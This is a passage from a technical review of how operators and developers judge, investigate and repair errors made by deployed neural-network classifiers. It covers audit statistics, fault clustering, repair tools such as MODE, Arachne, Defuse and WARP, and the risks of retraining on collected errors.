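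The statistical view is right that one error does not prove a defect, but as Cooper and colleagues point out, this leaves open who is responsible. An operator who answers "it was within the margin" has addressed only whether the network is defective.

### An error rate above the requirement

Avižienis and colleagues define dependability as the ability to avoid failures that are "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". This suggests that the product is defective if its error rate exceeds the requirement, which an operator can test.

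A random audit estimates the rate, but chance affects the result. If the true error rate is p and the audit covers n predictions, the probability of finding at least k errors is

$$P(X \ge k)=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

Suppose the requirement allows 1% of accepted predictions to be wrong, and an auditor checks 1,000 of them. A system exactly at the limit would produce 10 errors on average. It would produce 12 or more in about 30% of audits, so 12 errors are weak evidence of a violation. It would produce 16 or more in only about 5%. An auditor who finds 16 therefore has fairly good evidence that the system exceeds the limit.

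| Accepted predictions audited | Errors expected at the 1% limit | Errors needed as evidence of a violation | Chance of finding that many if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 7 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 16 | 85% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 63 | over 99% |

The third column gives the smallest number of errors that a system at the limit would reach in no more than 5% of audits. The last column shows that an audit with only 300 labels would usually fail to catch a system that makes twice as many errors as the requirement allows.

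Reviewers' mistakes can ruin the test. If a reviewer misjudges 5% of all predictions, an audit of 1,000 predictions with ten real errors yields about 59 reported errors, so an acceptable system would fail almost every time. If a second reviewer must confirm each report, the expected number falls to between 11 and 12.

A system exactly at its limit has about a 5% chance of failing any one audit, so over 12 monthly audits it has nearly an even chance of failing at least once. An operator who audits every month should therefore require stronger evidence from each audit, or repeat a failed audit before calling the system defective.

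The requirement can also set separate limits for more serious mistakes. Suppose it allows the network to call a malignant tumor benign in at most one of every 1,000 accepted predictions. Four such errors in an audit of 1,000 accepted predictions would then be good evidence of a violation, even if the total number of errors was well under 16. Some requirements apply to each input, for instance that a change too small for a person to see must not change the predicted class. A single confirmed counterexample violates such a requirement.

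If nobody has set a limit on the error rate, the rate measured in testing before deployment can serve as one. A network that had 1% errors in testing and has 3% in use makes more errors than its developers led users to expect. The two rates are comparable only if the tests covered inputs like those the system now receives and the developers measured the test rate with the detector in place.

Exceeding the limit shows that something is wrong with the product, but the cause may be a loose threshold, a change in the inputs, bad labels or the network itself. In Zhang, Harman and colleagues' terms, the audit has established a departure from the required conditions, but someone still has to find the imperfection that caused it.

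### Errors with a common cause

The other workable criterion is whether the errors come from an underlying fault. If many errors share a cause, developers have something definite to repair, even if the total error rate is acceptable. Counting faults also measures what is wrong better than counting errors. *CAFD* (2026) calls it highly misleading to compare testing methods by the number of failing inputs they find, because many inputs may fail for the same reason. A method that finds ten unrelated errors may have found more problems than one that finds 100 misclassified images of cows on beaches, which share one cause.

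Researchers can't tell from a list of misclassified inputs what caused the errors, so they estimate the causes by clustering. A pretrained network turns each misclassified input into a long list of numbers that describe it. A second program compresses the lists, and a third groups inputs whose numbers are close together. Researchers then treat each group, or cluster, as one fault.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives and Distribution*, tested whether the clusters of mistakes represent separate faults. For each of four datasets, they took one network and picked three of its clusters at random. They retrained the network on 85% of the inputs in one cluster, then measured accuracy on the other 15% and on all the other clusters. If the cluster represents a separate fault, retraining should correct errors in that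 cluster but not in the others.

| Task | Gain on the treated cluster | Gain on other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 67% | 21% |
| Steering angles from road images | 87% | 19% |
| Android malware | 81% | 32% |
| Film reviews | 79% | 16% |

The figures are average improvements in accuracy. In the classification tasks, the network had misclassified all these inputs before, so a gain of 67% means it now got about two-thirds of them right. Results on individual treated clusters varied more widely, from 56% to 99%.

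Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that each cluster represents a unique fault and that the retraining repairs only that fault. The first column suggests that the errors in a cluster have something in common, but the gains on other clusters weaken the claim that each fault is unique. Retraining on one cluster of malware errors corrected 42% of the errors in the other clusters, which would be unlikely if the clusters had unrelated causes.

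The gains elsewhere have two likely explanations. Several clusters may share part of a cause, such as a feature that the network generally weights too heavily, or some predictions may be so unstable that almost any retraining flips them. Cooper and colleagues point out that changing the order of the training examples can produce networks that behave differently. Retraining on an equally large random sample of errors would help to distinguish the two explanations by showing how many errors disappear when the clusters are ignored. The published comparison doesn't include this test.

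The samples are also small. The Android networks were right on about 99.2% of 21,336 test programs, which leaves roughly 165 errors across all the clusters. Even a cluster with a third of those errors would have only about eight inputs in the 15% set aside for measurement, so a single input would change the result by about 12 points.

The way researchers form the clusters gives another reason to doubt that each cluster corresponds to one fault. For the digits and road images, they grouped inputs using descriptions from ResNet-50, a different network from the one under test. These descriptions record how the inputs look, and inputs that look alike can fail for different reasons. Cluster quality also depends on which network produces the descriptions. For film reviews, the average quality score of the clusters, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.92 with one language model and 0.11 with another.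 A team that counts clusters to count faults could therefore get a different number by changing the model that describes the inputs.

Even a large gain on the treated cluster does not prove that the network was at fault. Training on similar examples usually helps with others like them. If the cluster consisted of violas that labelers had marked as violins, the network would learn to repeat the wrong labels more often, and its measured accuracy would rise.

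A cluster is more convincing evidence of a fault when someone can name the suspected cause and test it. If the network seems to rely on sand, a developer can place the same cow on sand and on grass and see whether the prediction changes. If it changes for most of the cows in the cluster, the developer has evidence of a fault regardless of how the clustering program grouped the photographs.

The two criteria can give different results. A network with an error rate of 5%, the maximum its requirement allows, probably still contains a fault worth repairing if it is wrong on 40% of one small group of inputs. Another network may exceed its limit with errors scattered over every class, perhaps because it is too small for the task. Developers can fairly call that network defective even though they have no single cause to remove.

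Both criteria can miss rare faults. Hashemifar and colleagues list the neural Trojan among the causes of misbehavior. An attacker tampers with the training so that the network works normally until a rare trigger, such as a particular sticker on a road sign, appears in the input. The trigger may never turn up in a random audit, and one misread sign doesn't form a cluster. But if an investigator puts the same sticker on other signs and the network misreads them too, that single accepted error has led the investigator to a bug.

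## What developers can do with a reported error

Developers can seldom identify the cause from one accepted error, but they can use it to start an investigation. How far they get depends first on what the report contains.

### What a useful report contains

Suppose the sign reader in a car labels a 50 km/h sign "80 km/h". The detector, which uses a distance score, accepts the input. A driver complains, and reviewers confirm the error. The operator could then send the developers this report:

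| Item | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The full camera frame and the cropped image that reached the network | Repeat the error and check the cropping |
| Output and score | "80 km/h", 0.97 | Confirm that a repeated run gives the same result |
| Detector's score | Distance 0.6, limit 1.0 | See whether the detector nearly rejected the input |
| Versions | Network 14, detector 5, training data from March | Find the exact system that failed |
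| Reviewers' verdict | "50 km/h", three out of three | Rule out a disputed label |
| Consequence | The display showed the wrong limit for 40 seconds | Decide how urgent the report is |
| Similar cases | Four other complaints about 50 km/h signs | Look for a shared cause |

People easily forget to record which version of the network made the error. If a team retrains every week, the network in service may no longer be that version. A developer who can't reproduce the error then can't tell whether an update fixed it or the report was mistaken.

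The report should also separate findings, such as the fact that three reviewers read "50", from hypotheses, such as the claim that the network can't read dirty signs. That hypothesis may mislead the developer.

### From ticket to cause

For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 engineers who maintain machine-learning systems at different companies. Six described on-call rotations, usually of one or two weeks. The engineer on call opens a ticket for each complaint or failure and writes up the major problems at the end of the shift. Ten described a central queue of bugs. The queue was often longer than the team could work through, so teams tagged tickets to decide what to debug first. In one team, three people met weekly to review all the failed predictions, and analysts then collected more data similar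 to those cases.

The developer investigating the misread sign first runs the stored image through network 14. If the network now outputs "50 km/h", something probably altered the image before it reached the network the first time. The engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed had encountered many such defects, including code that failed to remove apostrophes from text and a corrupted default value for missing data. Most of the bugs they described were one of a kind, so a checklist of known defects is of limited use. Here the network again outputs "80 km/h" with a score of 0.97, so the network itself makes the mistake.

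Next, the developer searches the log for accepted "80 km/h" predictions that resemble the reported one and has reviewers label 200 of them. The reviewers find 31 errors, 28 of which involve an older sign design with heavier digits. This pattern suggests a shared cause but does not prove one.

To test the idea, the developer checks the training data and finds that only 9 of the 1,800 photographs of 50 km/h signs show the old design, all 9 correctly labeled. The developer then thickens the digits in 100 photographs of ordinary 50 km/h signs, and the network's prediction changes to "80 km/h" for 64 of them. The network apparently relies on stroke thickness, and the training data contained too few old signs to correct this.

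*Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier version of the interview study, quotes an engineer who doubted that this kind of work counts as debugging. The engineer thought the model may have seen too few examples, and that the job is to collect more from the real world.

An error's priority depends on its consequences as well as its frequency. Suppose the cars pass 200,000 signs for 50 km/h a day, 1% of them have the old design, and the network misreads 60% of those. That makes 1,200 errors a day. In another ticket, the network may confuse two parking signs 5,000 times a day, but the car ignores both signs. The speed-limit ticket should come first.

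After a repair, the developer needs to check that the network now reads old signs, using photographs that were not used in the repair. Many of the interviewed engineers add live failures to the data they use to check later versions. Several organizations also release a new model in stages, starting with a small share of customers, to catch new problems before everyone receives it.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

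| Cause | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Code or preprocessing defect | The original image gives the right answer when the developer prepares it as in training | Correct the code; retrain only if the defect also affected the training data |
| Wrong labels | Similar training images carry the same wrong label | Correct the labels, then retrain |
| Missing or rare subgroup | Few similar training images, and many errors on inputs of that kind | Collect and label more examples, then retrain |
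| Misleading cue | Changing the cue alone changes the prediction | Add examples that break the link between cue and class |
| Ambiguity that no training can remove | Careful reviewers disagree about the same image | Obtain a better image, merge the classes or let the system decline to answer |
| Loose detector threshold | Many accepted predictions near the threshold are wrong | Reset the threshold using labeled inputs from actual use |

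An error can have more than one cause. The old signs are a rare subgroup, and stroke thickness is a misleading cue, but the same new photographs would help with both problems.

Lowering the detector's limit to reject a reported error makes sense only if labeled data show that predictions between the new limit and the old one are often wrong. In the example, the limit would have to fall from 1.0 to below 0.6. If 30% of correct predictions have distances between 0.6 and 1.0, the detector would reject all of those too.

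### Temporary measures

Collecting photographs and retraining can take weeks. The engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed also found that fixing a bug in a live system usually took a long time, so they looked for ways to restore service quickly.

The most common fix was to add a rule. One team's model for finding names in text kept missing the Egyptian president, whose name has many spellings. An engineer added a rule that recognized similar spellings, because retraining would have meant relabeling all the training data. For the sign reader, a rule could hide the speed limit whenever the network reads "80 km/h" and the map lists 50. This rule would also hide some correct readings where the map is out of date.

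Rules are easier to add than to remove. One engineer considered it too risky to remove old filters even after the model had improved, because other parts of the system might depend on them. A temporary rule should therefore have an owner and a review date, or it will probably become permanent.

An operator can also narrow the permitted use, for example by switching off sign reading in the region that still has old signs. This stops the errors immediately but also loses every correct reading there.

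Developers can also return to an earlier version, and five of the engineers kept an older or simpler model ready for this. It helps only if the earlier version does better on the reported cases. Suppose network 14 misreads 60% of the old signs and 1.2% of the other 50 km/h signs, while network 13 misreads 20% and 1.5%. Going back to network 13 would prevent 800 errors a day on old signs and add 594 on the others. Whether that is an improvement depends on where the 594 additional errors occur.

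### MODE: choosing the training data

Researchers have built tools to repair networks with less data or less disruption than ordinary retraining. Most of the well-known tools date from 2018 to 2022, and their results come from networks that are small by current standards. Those results are now mainly of historical interest, but newer work still builds on the techniques.

*MODE* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2018) starts with a class that the network handles badly and looks for the internal features behind the mistakes. The program works in four steps.

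1. It chooses a layer of the network. For each layer in turn, it freezes everything up to that layer and trains a new output layer on top. It stops when going one layer further hardly changes the results.
2. It measures how much each feature in the chosen layer counts toward each class, using the weights of the new output layer, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.
3. It compares these values between groups of inputs. Subtracting the values for correctly classified inputs from those for misclassified ones shows which features matter mainly for mistakes. Comparing two classes shows which features distinguish them.
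4. It scores the available images and retrains the network on the best ones, mixed with random images.

If v lists the feature values of an image and D lists the differences from step 3, the score is

$$r = v \cdot D = \sum_i v_i D_i$$

Suppose D is 0.8 for a feature distinctive of the correct class and −0.5 for a feature more typical of another class. An image with feature values of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.67, and one with values of 0.2 and 0.9 scores −0.29, so the program would choose the first image.

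Ma and colleagues tested the method on 15 networks that classify images of handwritten digits and clothing, repairing two weak classes in each. Average accuracy on the weak classes rose from 75% to 93%. Retraining on artificially generated images, without selecting them, reached only 85% and took about 11 times as long. A test on face recognition was a fairer comparison because both methods drew 1,000 images from the same reserve. Accuracy on one weak class rose from 65% to 84% with selected images and to 72% with random ones.

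The results probably overstate what a developer would gain. Ma and colleagues trained most of the networks on only 30% of the data and kept half for repairs, so there was plenty of room for improvement. They also decided when to stop by measuring test accuracy after each batch of new images, so the test images influenced the repair.

The proportion of selected images also matters. Ma and colleagues mixed one selected image with every three random ones. When they raised the selected share from 25% to 45% on one network, accuracy on the weak class rose quickly at first, but the network then overfitted and accuracy fell both for that class and overall. They report that their repairs introduced no new bugs, but they base this on overall accuracy, which can rise even when a network starts getting some inputs wrong that it used to get right.

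For the misread signs, the method would need a reserve that contains photographs of old signs, because it can only select the most useful photographs already in the reserve.

### Arachne: changing a few weights

*Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) describes Arachne, a tool that repairs networks without new training data. It looks for a small number of weights that cause an error and searches for better values for them.

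Arachne considers only the weights that lead into the last layer. For each weight, it measures the gradient, which shows how strongly a small change in the weight would affect the error, and the weight's current contribution to the output, which is the weight multiplied by the value it receives. It keeps each weight for which no other candidate is better on both measures. In the tests, this left about five weights on average, although the last layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 40,960.

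The search for new values uses a particle swarm, a group of 100 candidate solutions that move toward the best values found so far. Arachne rates each candidate by

$$\frac{N_{\text{patched}}+1}{L_{\text{wrong}}+1}+\frac{N_{\text{intact}}+1}{L_{\text{right}}+1}$$

N_patched is the number of errors the candidate corrects, and N_intact is the number of predictions that stay correct in a sample of 200 that were correct before. L_wrong and L_right are the network's losses on the errors and on that sample. Each loss is lower when the network gives the correct labels higher probabilities.

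Suppose there is one error to correct. Without a patch, the losses are 3 on the error and 0.1 on the 200 correct predictions, so the rating is 183.0. If a patch corrects the error and lowers its loss to 0.2, but breaks one of the 200 correct predictions, the rating is 183.5. If it breaks two, the rating is 182.6. The patch therefore rates higher than no patch if it introduces one new error in the sample, but lower if it introduces two.

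Sohn and colleagues used Arachne to try to correct one misclassified training image at a time. It succeeded in 20% of attempts on clothing images, 63% on traffic signs and 37% on CIFAR-10, but never when it randomly chose which weights to change. When they targeted the most common CIFAR-10 mistake, classifying cats as dogs, Arachne reduced such mistakes by 27.5% on training images and 21.3% on test images.

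Sohn and colleagues describe these repairs as more focused than retraining. The counts for CIFAR-10 test images support this only in part.

| Method | Errors corrected | Correct predictions broken | Broken for each correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arachne | 106 | 98 | 0.92 |
| Retraining on the same few inputs | 549 | 452 | 0.82 |

Arachne changed far fewer predictions than retraining did, but it broke more for each one it corrected. About half of the predictions it broke were for images of dogs, as one would expect after making the network more likely to predict "cat". On the clothing images, it broke 89 predictions and corrected 67. Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that the retraining they compared it with was very simple.

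The damage also builds up with repeated repairs. In another test, Sohn and colleagues used Arachne on 20 new errors by a fully trained network, one after another, and it corrected 15. Accuracy on 5,000 other images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, or about 115 more errors. They present Arachne as a stopgap until developers can retrain properly, and given this loss of accuracy, it seems best to use it for very few errors at a time.

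### Defuse: generating similar failures

A developer with one example of a failure may want hundreds more. *Defuse* (Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi, 2021) generates them with a variational autoencoder, the kind of model that Dola and colleagues used to check validity. The autoencoder reduces each training image to 10 or 15 numbers. *Defuse* changes these numbers slightly, rebuilds the image and keeps it if the network's prediction differs from the original label.

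A second program groups these suspected failures by their compressed form. People then label ten images from each group, with five workers per image. If the network is wrong on more than half, the group counts as a failure region and all its images receive the same label. Labeling this way takes little work, because the developers can generate as many more images from the region as they need.

Finally, Slack and colleagues train the network further by minimizing

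$$\mathcal{L}(D) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(D_f)$$

where D is the original training data, D_f is the set of labeled failures, and λ sets how much weight the failures receive.

| Collection | Failure regions | Accuracy on generated failures | Accuracy on ordinary test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19 | 29.1% → 96.4% | 98.3% → 99.1% |
| SVHN | 6 | 31.2% → 99.9% | 93.2% → 92.8% |
| German traffic signs | 8 | 27.8% → 85.6% | 98.7% → 97.7% |

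The traffic-sign failures included some 50 km/h signs that the network read as 80. Accuracy on ordinary test images dropped from 98.7% to 97.7%, so errors on the 6,315 images rose from about 82 to about 145. Slack and colleagues regard this effect as minor, which is hard to accept for traffic signs.

The large gains in the middle column were also measured on generated images from the same regions that supplied the new training images, so they don't show how much the network improved on real photographs of the same kind. Some of the labels are doubtful too. For generated house numbers in the failure regions, an average of 67% of workers chose the majority label, compared with 83% elsewhere, so some of the "failures" may be images that are hard to read.

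Defuse begins by searching for failures of any kind, so it may not find the reported one. The autoencoder learned from the training images, and if these include only nine old signs, it may never generate a convincing image of an old sign.

### Provable repair

Arachne and Defuse can fail to correct the reported input. Provable repair aims to guarantee that it is corrected. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) describes PRDNN, an earlier method that looks for the smallest change to a single layer. The repaired network gives the correct output for the listed inputs and similar ones, and keeps its behavior on dissimilar inputs.

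*WARP* (2026) applies the idea to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, used as classifiers. It changes only one layer, shortly before the output. The developer supplies a list of errors to correct and a list of correct predictions to preserve.

For each input x on either list, the margin m_x is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit. The prediction is right when the margin is positive. If g_x describes how the margin responds to small changes in the layer's weights, the task is roughly to find the smallest change Δ that satisfies every condition:

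$$\min_{\Delta} \|\Delta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad m_x + g_x \cdot \Delta \ge \gamma \ \text{ for all listed } x$$

where γ is a small positive number. This is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently.

For the misread sign, suppose the logit is 3 for "50 km/h" and 5 for "80 km/h", so the margin is −2. With γ = 0.1, the margin has to rise by 2.1. If g_x has length 4, the smallest change that achieves this has length 2.1/4, or about 0.53. The formula treats the network as linear, which is only approximately true, so WARP solves the problem repeatedly and derives its guarantees from the margins it actually reaches.

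Each listed input adds a condition, so a long list may leave no solution, especially in a layer with few weights. WARP's guarantee covers only the repaired inputs, not the next old sign that a car passes. It also depends on the reviewers' labels, so if a label is wrong, WARP guarantees the wrong answer for that input.

Other methods work only on certain kinds of network. REASSURE adds a small patch network that corrects the output for inputs close to the failing one. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) found that it requires at least three consecutive fully connected layers, which many image networks lack.

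### Repair methods compared in 2025

You et al. tested 16 repair methods, including Arachne and REASSURE, on five image collections under the same conditions. They used separate sets of images for repair, for choosing the best repaired network and for the final test, because some earlier studies had mixed these sets.

| What the method changes | Methods tested | Average relative change in accuracy |
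|---|---|---|
| The whole network, usually by retraining on chosen or altered data | 6 | +0.17% |
| One layer, or an added patch | 2 | −0.50% |
| Selected neurons or weights | 8 | −1.01% |

Retraining the whole network did best, but the average gain was tiny. The true average may be even lower, because You and colleagues give no accuracy figures for cases where a method reduced accuracy by more than 10%, and the averages appear to leave those cases out. The best single result was a relative gain of about 5% for HUDD, which groups failures by the network's internal responses and retrains on similar images.

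The methods also worked less well on larger networks. Arachne corrected 12.7% of the errors on MNIST, 5.4% on CIFAR-10 and 0.34% on ImageNet, where it fixed about 24 of some 7,000 errors. Anyone relying on its original tests, which used small datasets, would have expected it to correct many more.

You et al. also counted new errors, meaning test images that the network classified correctly before the repair and wrongly afterwards. On CIFAR-10, the retraining method Apricot produced new errors on 5.4% of test images, or about 270 of 5,000. FSGMix, which trains on slightly altered copies of the original images, produced almost none. New errors matter even when total accuracy stays the same, because users may have learned where they can rely on the old network. You et al. give the example of doctors who are used to one version of a diagnostic system and don't expect the next version's mistakes.

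No method was the best at repairing errors while also improving accuracy and preserving fairness, resistance to attacks and previously correct predictions. You et al. cite interviews in which practitioners gave two reasons for not using such tools: inconsistent evidence that they work, and fear of side effects. The comparison supports both concerns. A developer with suitable new data should normally try retraining first and keep the specialized tools for cases where retraining is impossible or too slow.

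### Correcting the input or the answer

Some systems leave the network unchanged and step in when it receives a difficult input. *Repairing Failure-inducing Inputs with Input Reflection* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) presents InputReflector, which measures the distance from each new image to the nearest training image and compares it with two limits.

- Below the lower limit, the image counts as in-distribution and goes to the network as usual.
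- Above the upper limit, the image counts as out-of-distribution, and the system raises an alarm.
- Between the limits, the system finds the most similar training image and returns that image's label instead of the network's prediction.

The last rule is meant for familiar objects under unfamiliar conditions, such as blurred or brightened photographs. On a mixture of ordinary and altered images, InputReflector reached an average accuracy of 80.09%. Adding blurred images to the training data gave 79.71%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The original networks reached only about 49%, largely because the researchers had made each alteration just strong enough to cause the network to fail.

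InputReflector does nothing for most accepted errors. It sends every image that it classifies as in-distribution straight to the network, so the misread sign would reach the network unchanged if its distance was below the lower limit. Reducing that limit might not help, because with so few old signs in the training data, the most similar training image could easily be an 80 km/h sign.

A system that checks the network's answer can catch some of these errors. In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues present SelfChecker++, which compares the class suggested by the network's inner layers with its final prediction. If most of the chosen layers disagree with the prediction, it raises an alarm and offers another answer. It raised alarms for 63.1% of wrong predictions and 5.8% of correct ones.

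At those rates, it would flag 192 of the 304 in-distribution errors that the detector accepted in the earlier example of 10,000 inputs. It would also flag about 500 of the 8,664 correct predictions, so only 28% of its alarms would be correct. The true share is probably lower, because errors that have already passed one detector tend to be harder to catch. An old sign whose thick digits mislead the inner layers as well as the output would still raise no alarm.

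## What happens when the errors are added to the training data

A team that has labeled some accepted errors can retrain the network on them, whether or not anyone has called them bugs or found their cause. The result depends heavily on what else the team trains on. A badly chosen set of examples can make the network worse, even if every label is right.

### New examples alone, or old and new together

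Retraining usually starts from the network's existing weights and makes a few more passes over the examples, either the new ones alone or old and new together. Training reduces the network's loss. If ℓ(x) is the loss on example x, O the old examples and N the new ones, training on the new examples alone minimizes

$$\sum_{x \in N} \ell(x)$$

and training on both minimizes

$$\sum_{x \in O} \ell(x) + \lambda \sum_{x \in N} \ell(x)$$

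where λ is the weight of each new example, normally 1.

The first sum contains no old examples, so nothing in the training prevents the network from starting to get them wrong, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The second sum reduces this risk by including the old examples, but a few new examples may then have little effect on the training. If a team adds 100 errors to 50,000 old examples, the errors make up 0.2% of the data. To give them a tenth of the total weight, the team would need to set λ to about 56.

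In *An Empirical Study on Data Distribution-Aware Test Selection for Deep Learning Enhancement*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) compared the two procedures on three image and two text collections. They mixed familiar inputs with OOD ones, such as rotated images or reviews from another source, in 11 proportions. They then labeled some of the mixture, retrained the network and measured its accuracy on the original test set and on one with the same mixture as the new data. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they labeled 10% of the new inputs.

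| OOD share of the new data | New alone: original test | New alone: new test | Old and new: original test | Old and new: new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −27.4 | +29.7 | 0.0 | +25.9 |
| 50% | −8.1 | +7.9 | +0.4 | +10.9 |
| 0% | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.7 | +0.6 |

Training on the new examples alone did better on the new test set than training on old and new data together only when at least 80% of the new data was OOD, and in those cases it greatly reduced accuracy on the original test set. Across all settings, training on both did better on the original test set in 512 of 550 comparisons.

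The bottom row, which comes closest to adding in-distribution inputs, shows changes of less than a point, probably because the networks had already learned from thousands of similar examples. A team that retrains with a few hundred additional familiar inputs can expect a small gain at best, unless those inputs fill a particular gap in the training data.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared the procedures on two other tasks, retraining on 50 to 200 new inputs at a time. The first task was to predict steering angles from road images, with accuracy defined as 100% minus a measure of the typical error in the angle. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 points with old and new data together and 1.7 points with new data alone.

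This two-point advantage comes from one of the eight driving settings, in which half the images contained adversarial changes. The gain there was 27.9 points with mixed data and 7.9 with new data alone. Across the other seven settings, new data alone did slightly better, with an average gain of 0.8 points against 0.3. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to the effect of retraining on ordinary road images.

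The second task was to recognize malware among Android apps. Retraining on new data alone gave higher accuracy than retraining on mixed data in 25 of 28 comparisons, by about one point on average. But both procedures often made the network worse. Mixed data lowered its accuracy in 20 of the 28 comparisons, and new data alone did so in 15. The networks were first trained on apps collected in 2017. On test sets where half the apps came from 2018 or 2019, retraining on mixed data lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 5.1 points.

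Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the two tasks differ because of how the data are represented. Each app is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones, nearly all zeros, so a small change can reverse the classification. They did not test this explanation. Their results for the 2019 apps also show that the averages depend on how the new examples were chosen. Of 15 ways of choosing them, 13 raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.2 points, and the other two lowered it by 13.9 and 27.9 points.

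### When every new example is an error

The method behind the 27.9-point loss picks inputs whose internal values lie unusually close to those of another class. On average it picked 125 apps, all of which the network had misclassified. A random selection of the same size contained about five errors and raised accuracy by 0.8 points.

Training only on errors cannot fully explain the damage, because the method behind the 13.9-point loss picked only about four errors. The damage was also much smaller when the old data stayed in the training set. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained four networks on old and new film reviews together. Selections that were almost entirely errors lowered the networks' average accuracy by 1.5 points, while random selections raised it by 0.9.

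Correct labels can still do harm. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 photographs of small, pale, furry animals that the network cannot tell apart. According to their owners, 900 are cats and 100 are dogs. The network predicts "cat" every time, which is the best it can do, and is wrong on the 100 dogs. A team then adds ten more copies of each misclassified photograph to the training data.

| Look-alikes in the training data | Cats | Dogs | Best answer | Error rate in use |
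|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 900 | 100 | "Cat" | 10% |
| Original data, each error added ten times | 900 | 1,100 | "Dog" | 90% |
| The errors alone | 0 | 100 | "Dog" | 90% |
| Original data and 200 new look-alikes chosen at random | 1,080 | 120 | "Cat" | 10% |

In the second row, dogs are now the majority in the training data but still only a tenth of the animals the system receives. The network now predicts "dog" every time, so it is wrong on all the cats.

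Whether the detector limits the damage depends on the training data. A calibrated network trained on the second row's data gives "dog" a probability of 1,100/2,000, or 55%, so a softmax threshold of 0.9 rejects these predictions. If the network is trained on the errors alone, its training data contains no cats that look like this, so its score for "dog" approaches 100%. The detector then accepts the predictions, and 900 of every 1,000 are high-confidence errors.

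In general, let e be the error rate in a group of look-alikes and k the number of extra copies of each error. The majority changes when

$$(1+k)\,e > 1-e$$

Reversing the answer takes more than eight extra copies at an error rate of 10%, but only one at 40%, because 400 dogs become 800 and outnumber the 600 cats. The groups where the network does worst are therefore the easiest to overcorrect. The weight of 56 from the earlier calculation has the same effect as 56 extra copies, so it would reverse the answer in any such group with an error rate above 1.7%.

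Most real photographs of cats and dogs contain features that distinguish the two, and training on the errors may help the network learn them. But the network also needs cats for comparison, because if it is trained only on dogs, it can reduce the loss just by predicting "dog" more often.

### Sampling correct cases too

The example also points to the remedy. Let q be the true share of dogs in the group. If the team includes each dog in the new data with probability s_d and each cat with probability s_c, the expected share of dogs in the new data is about

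$$q' = \frac{q\,s_d}{q\,s_d + (1-q)\,s_c}$$

If the team collects only errors, s_c is 0 and q′ is 1, whatever the true share is. If s_d and s_c are equal, q′ equals q. So the team should include correctly classified inputs from the same group at the same rate as errors. This need not add labeling work, because a reviewer who audits accepted predictions has to label the correct ones anyway. An audit of 300 predictions that finds 15 errors also yields 285 correct examples, which the team should keep.

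If a team wants to train on all the errors it has found but cannot label every correct case, it can weight each example by one divided by its chance of being included. Suppose the errors are 100 dogs and the correct cases are 900 cats, and the team uses all the dogs and a random 100 of the cats. Each cat had a one-in-nine chance of inclusion, so it gets a weight of 9, and the weighted totals are again 900 cats and 100 dogs. However, an unusual or mislabeled cat in the sample also counts nine times.

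Weighting requires the team to know those chances. The team knows them for a planned random sample but not for complaints. It can still use complaints to identify a group, then draw a random sample from that group for training.

### Errors the detector accepts and errors it rejects

In *Cats are not fish*, Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020) studied whether some errors are better training material than others, using 42 networks and 1.2 million test inputs. They distinguish errors that reveal a weakness in the network from outliers that it cannot handle because it lacks training data of that kind. In the best case, retraining that took this distinction into account did 21.5% better than retraining that ignored it.

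Berend (2021), in *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing*, reports a smaller experiment on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. It had four steps.

1. A program altered training images with geometric and color changes and kept those that the network misclassified.
2. A detector scored each error. Errors counted as in-distribution if their score was below the 99th percentile of scores for the training data.
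3. Berend retrained the network on its original training data plus 10,000 errors. These were a random selection, in-distribution errors only or OOD errors only.
4. Berend tested the retrained networks on 2,000 other generated errors.

Networks retrained on in-distribution errors were 10.05% more accurate than those retrained on a random selection. Retraining on out-of-distribution errors alone reduced accuracy by an average of 54.62%.

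The second figure is hard to interpret because Berend does not say what accuracy fell from. The test set consists of the original network's errors, so that network would score zero on it and can't be the baseline. The comparison is probably with another retrained network. It is also unclear where all the training examples came from, because the published counts for handwritten digits include only 1,760 errors that the detector rejected, far fewer than 10,000.

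A more serious limitation is that the test set contains only generated errors, so it does not show whether the network still classifies ordinary images correctly. In the example with cats and dogs, a network retrained on the dogs alone would classify all the remaining misclassified dogs correctly and score full marks on such a test. The result supports choosing in-distribution errors over a random selection if the aim is to correct more errors of the kind the program generates, but it does not show that retraining on them improves the network overall.

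"In-distribution" here also means only that the detector accepted the image. The experiment therefore resembles the situation of an operator whose accepted errors include some OOD inputs that the detector missed, but it is weaker evidence about errors that truly belong to the training distribution. The detector rejected between 8% and 55% of the errors, depending on the image collection and the rule that guided the generator. *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness* (2024) assessed four automatic checks of whether a generated input is valid and found them right only 49% to 77% of the time.

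Wrong labels may partly explain why OOD errors did so badly as training data. The generator returns some altered images to its pool and alters them again, so the changes can accumulate until the original label is wrong. A detector that rejects such images improves the training data by removing bad labels, whether or not the images are actually out of distribution.

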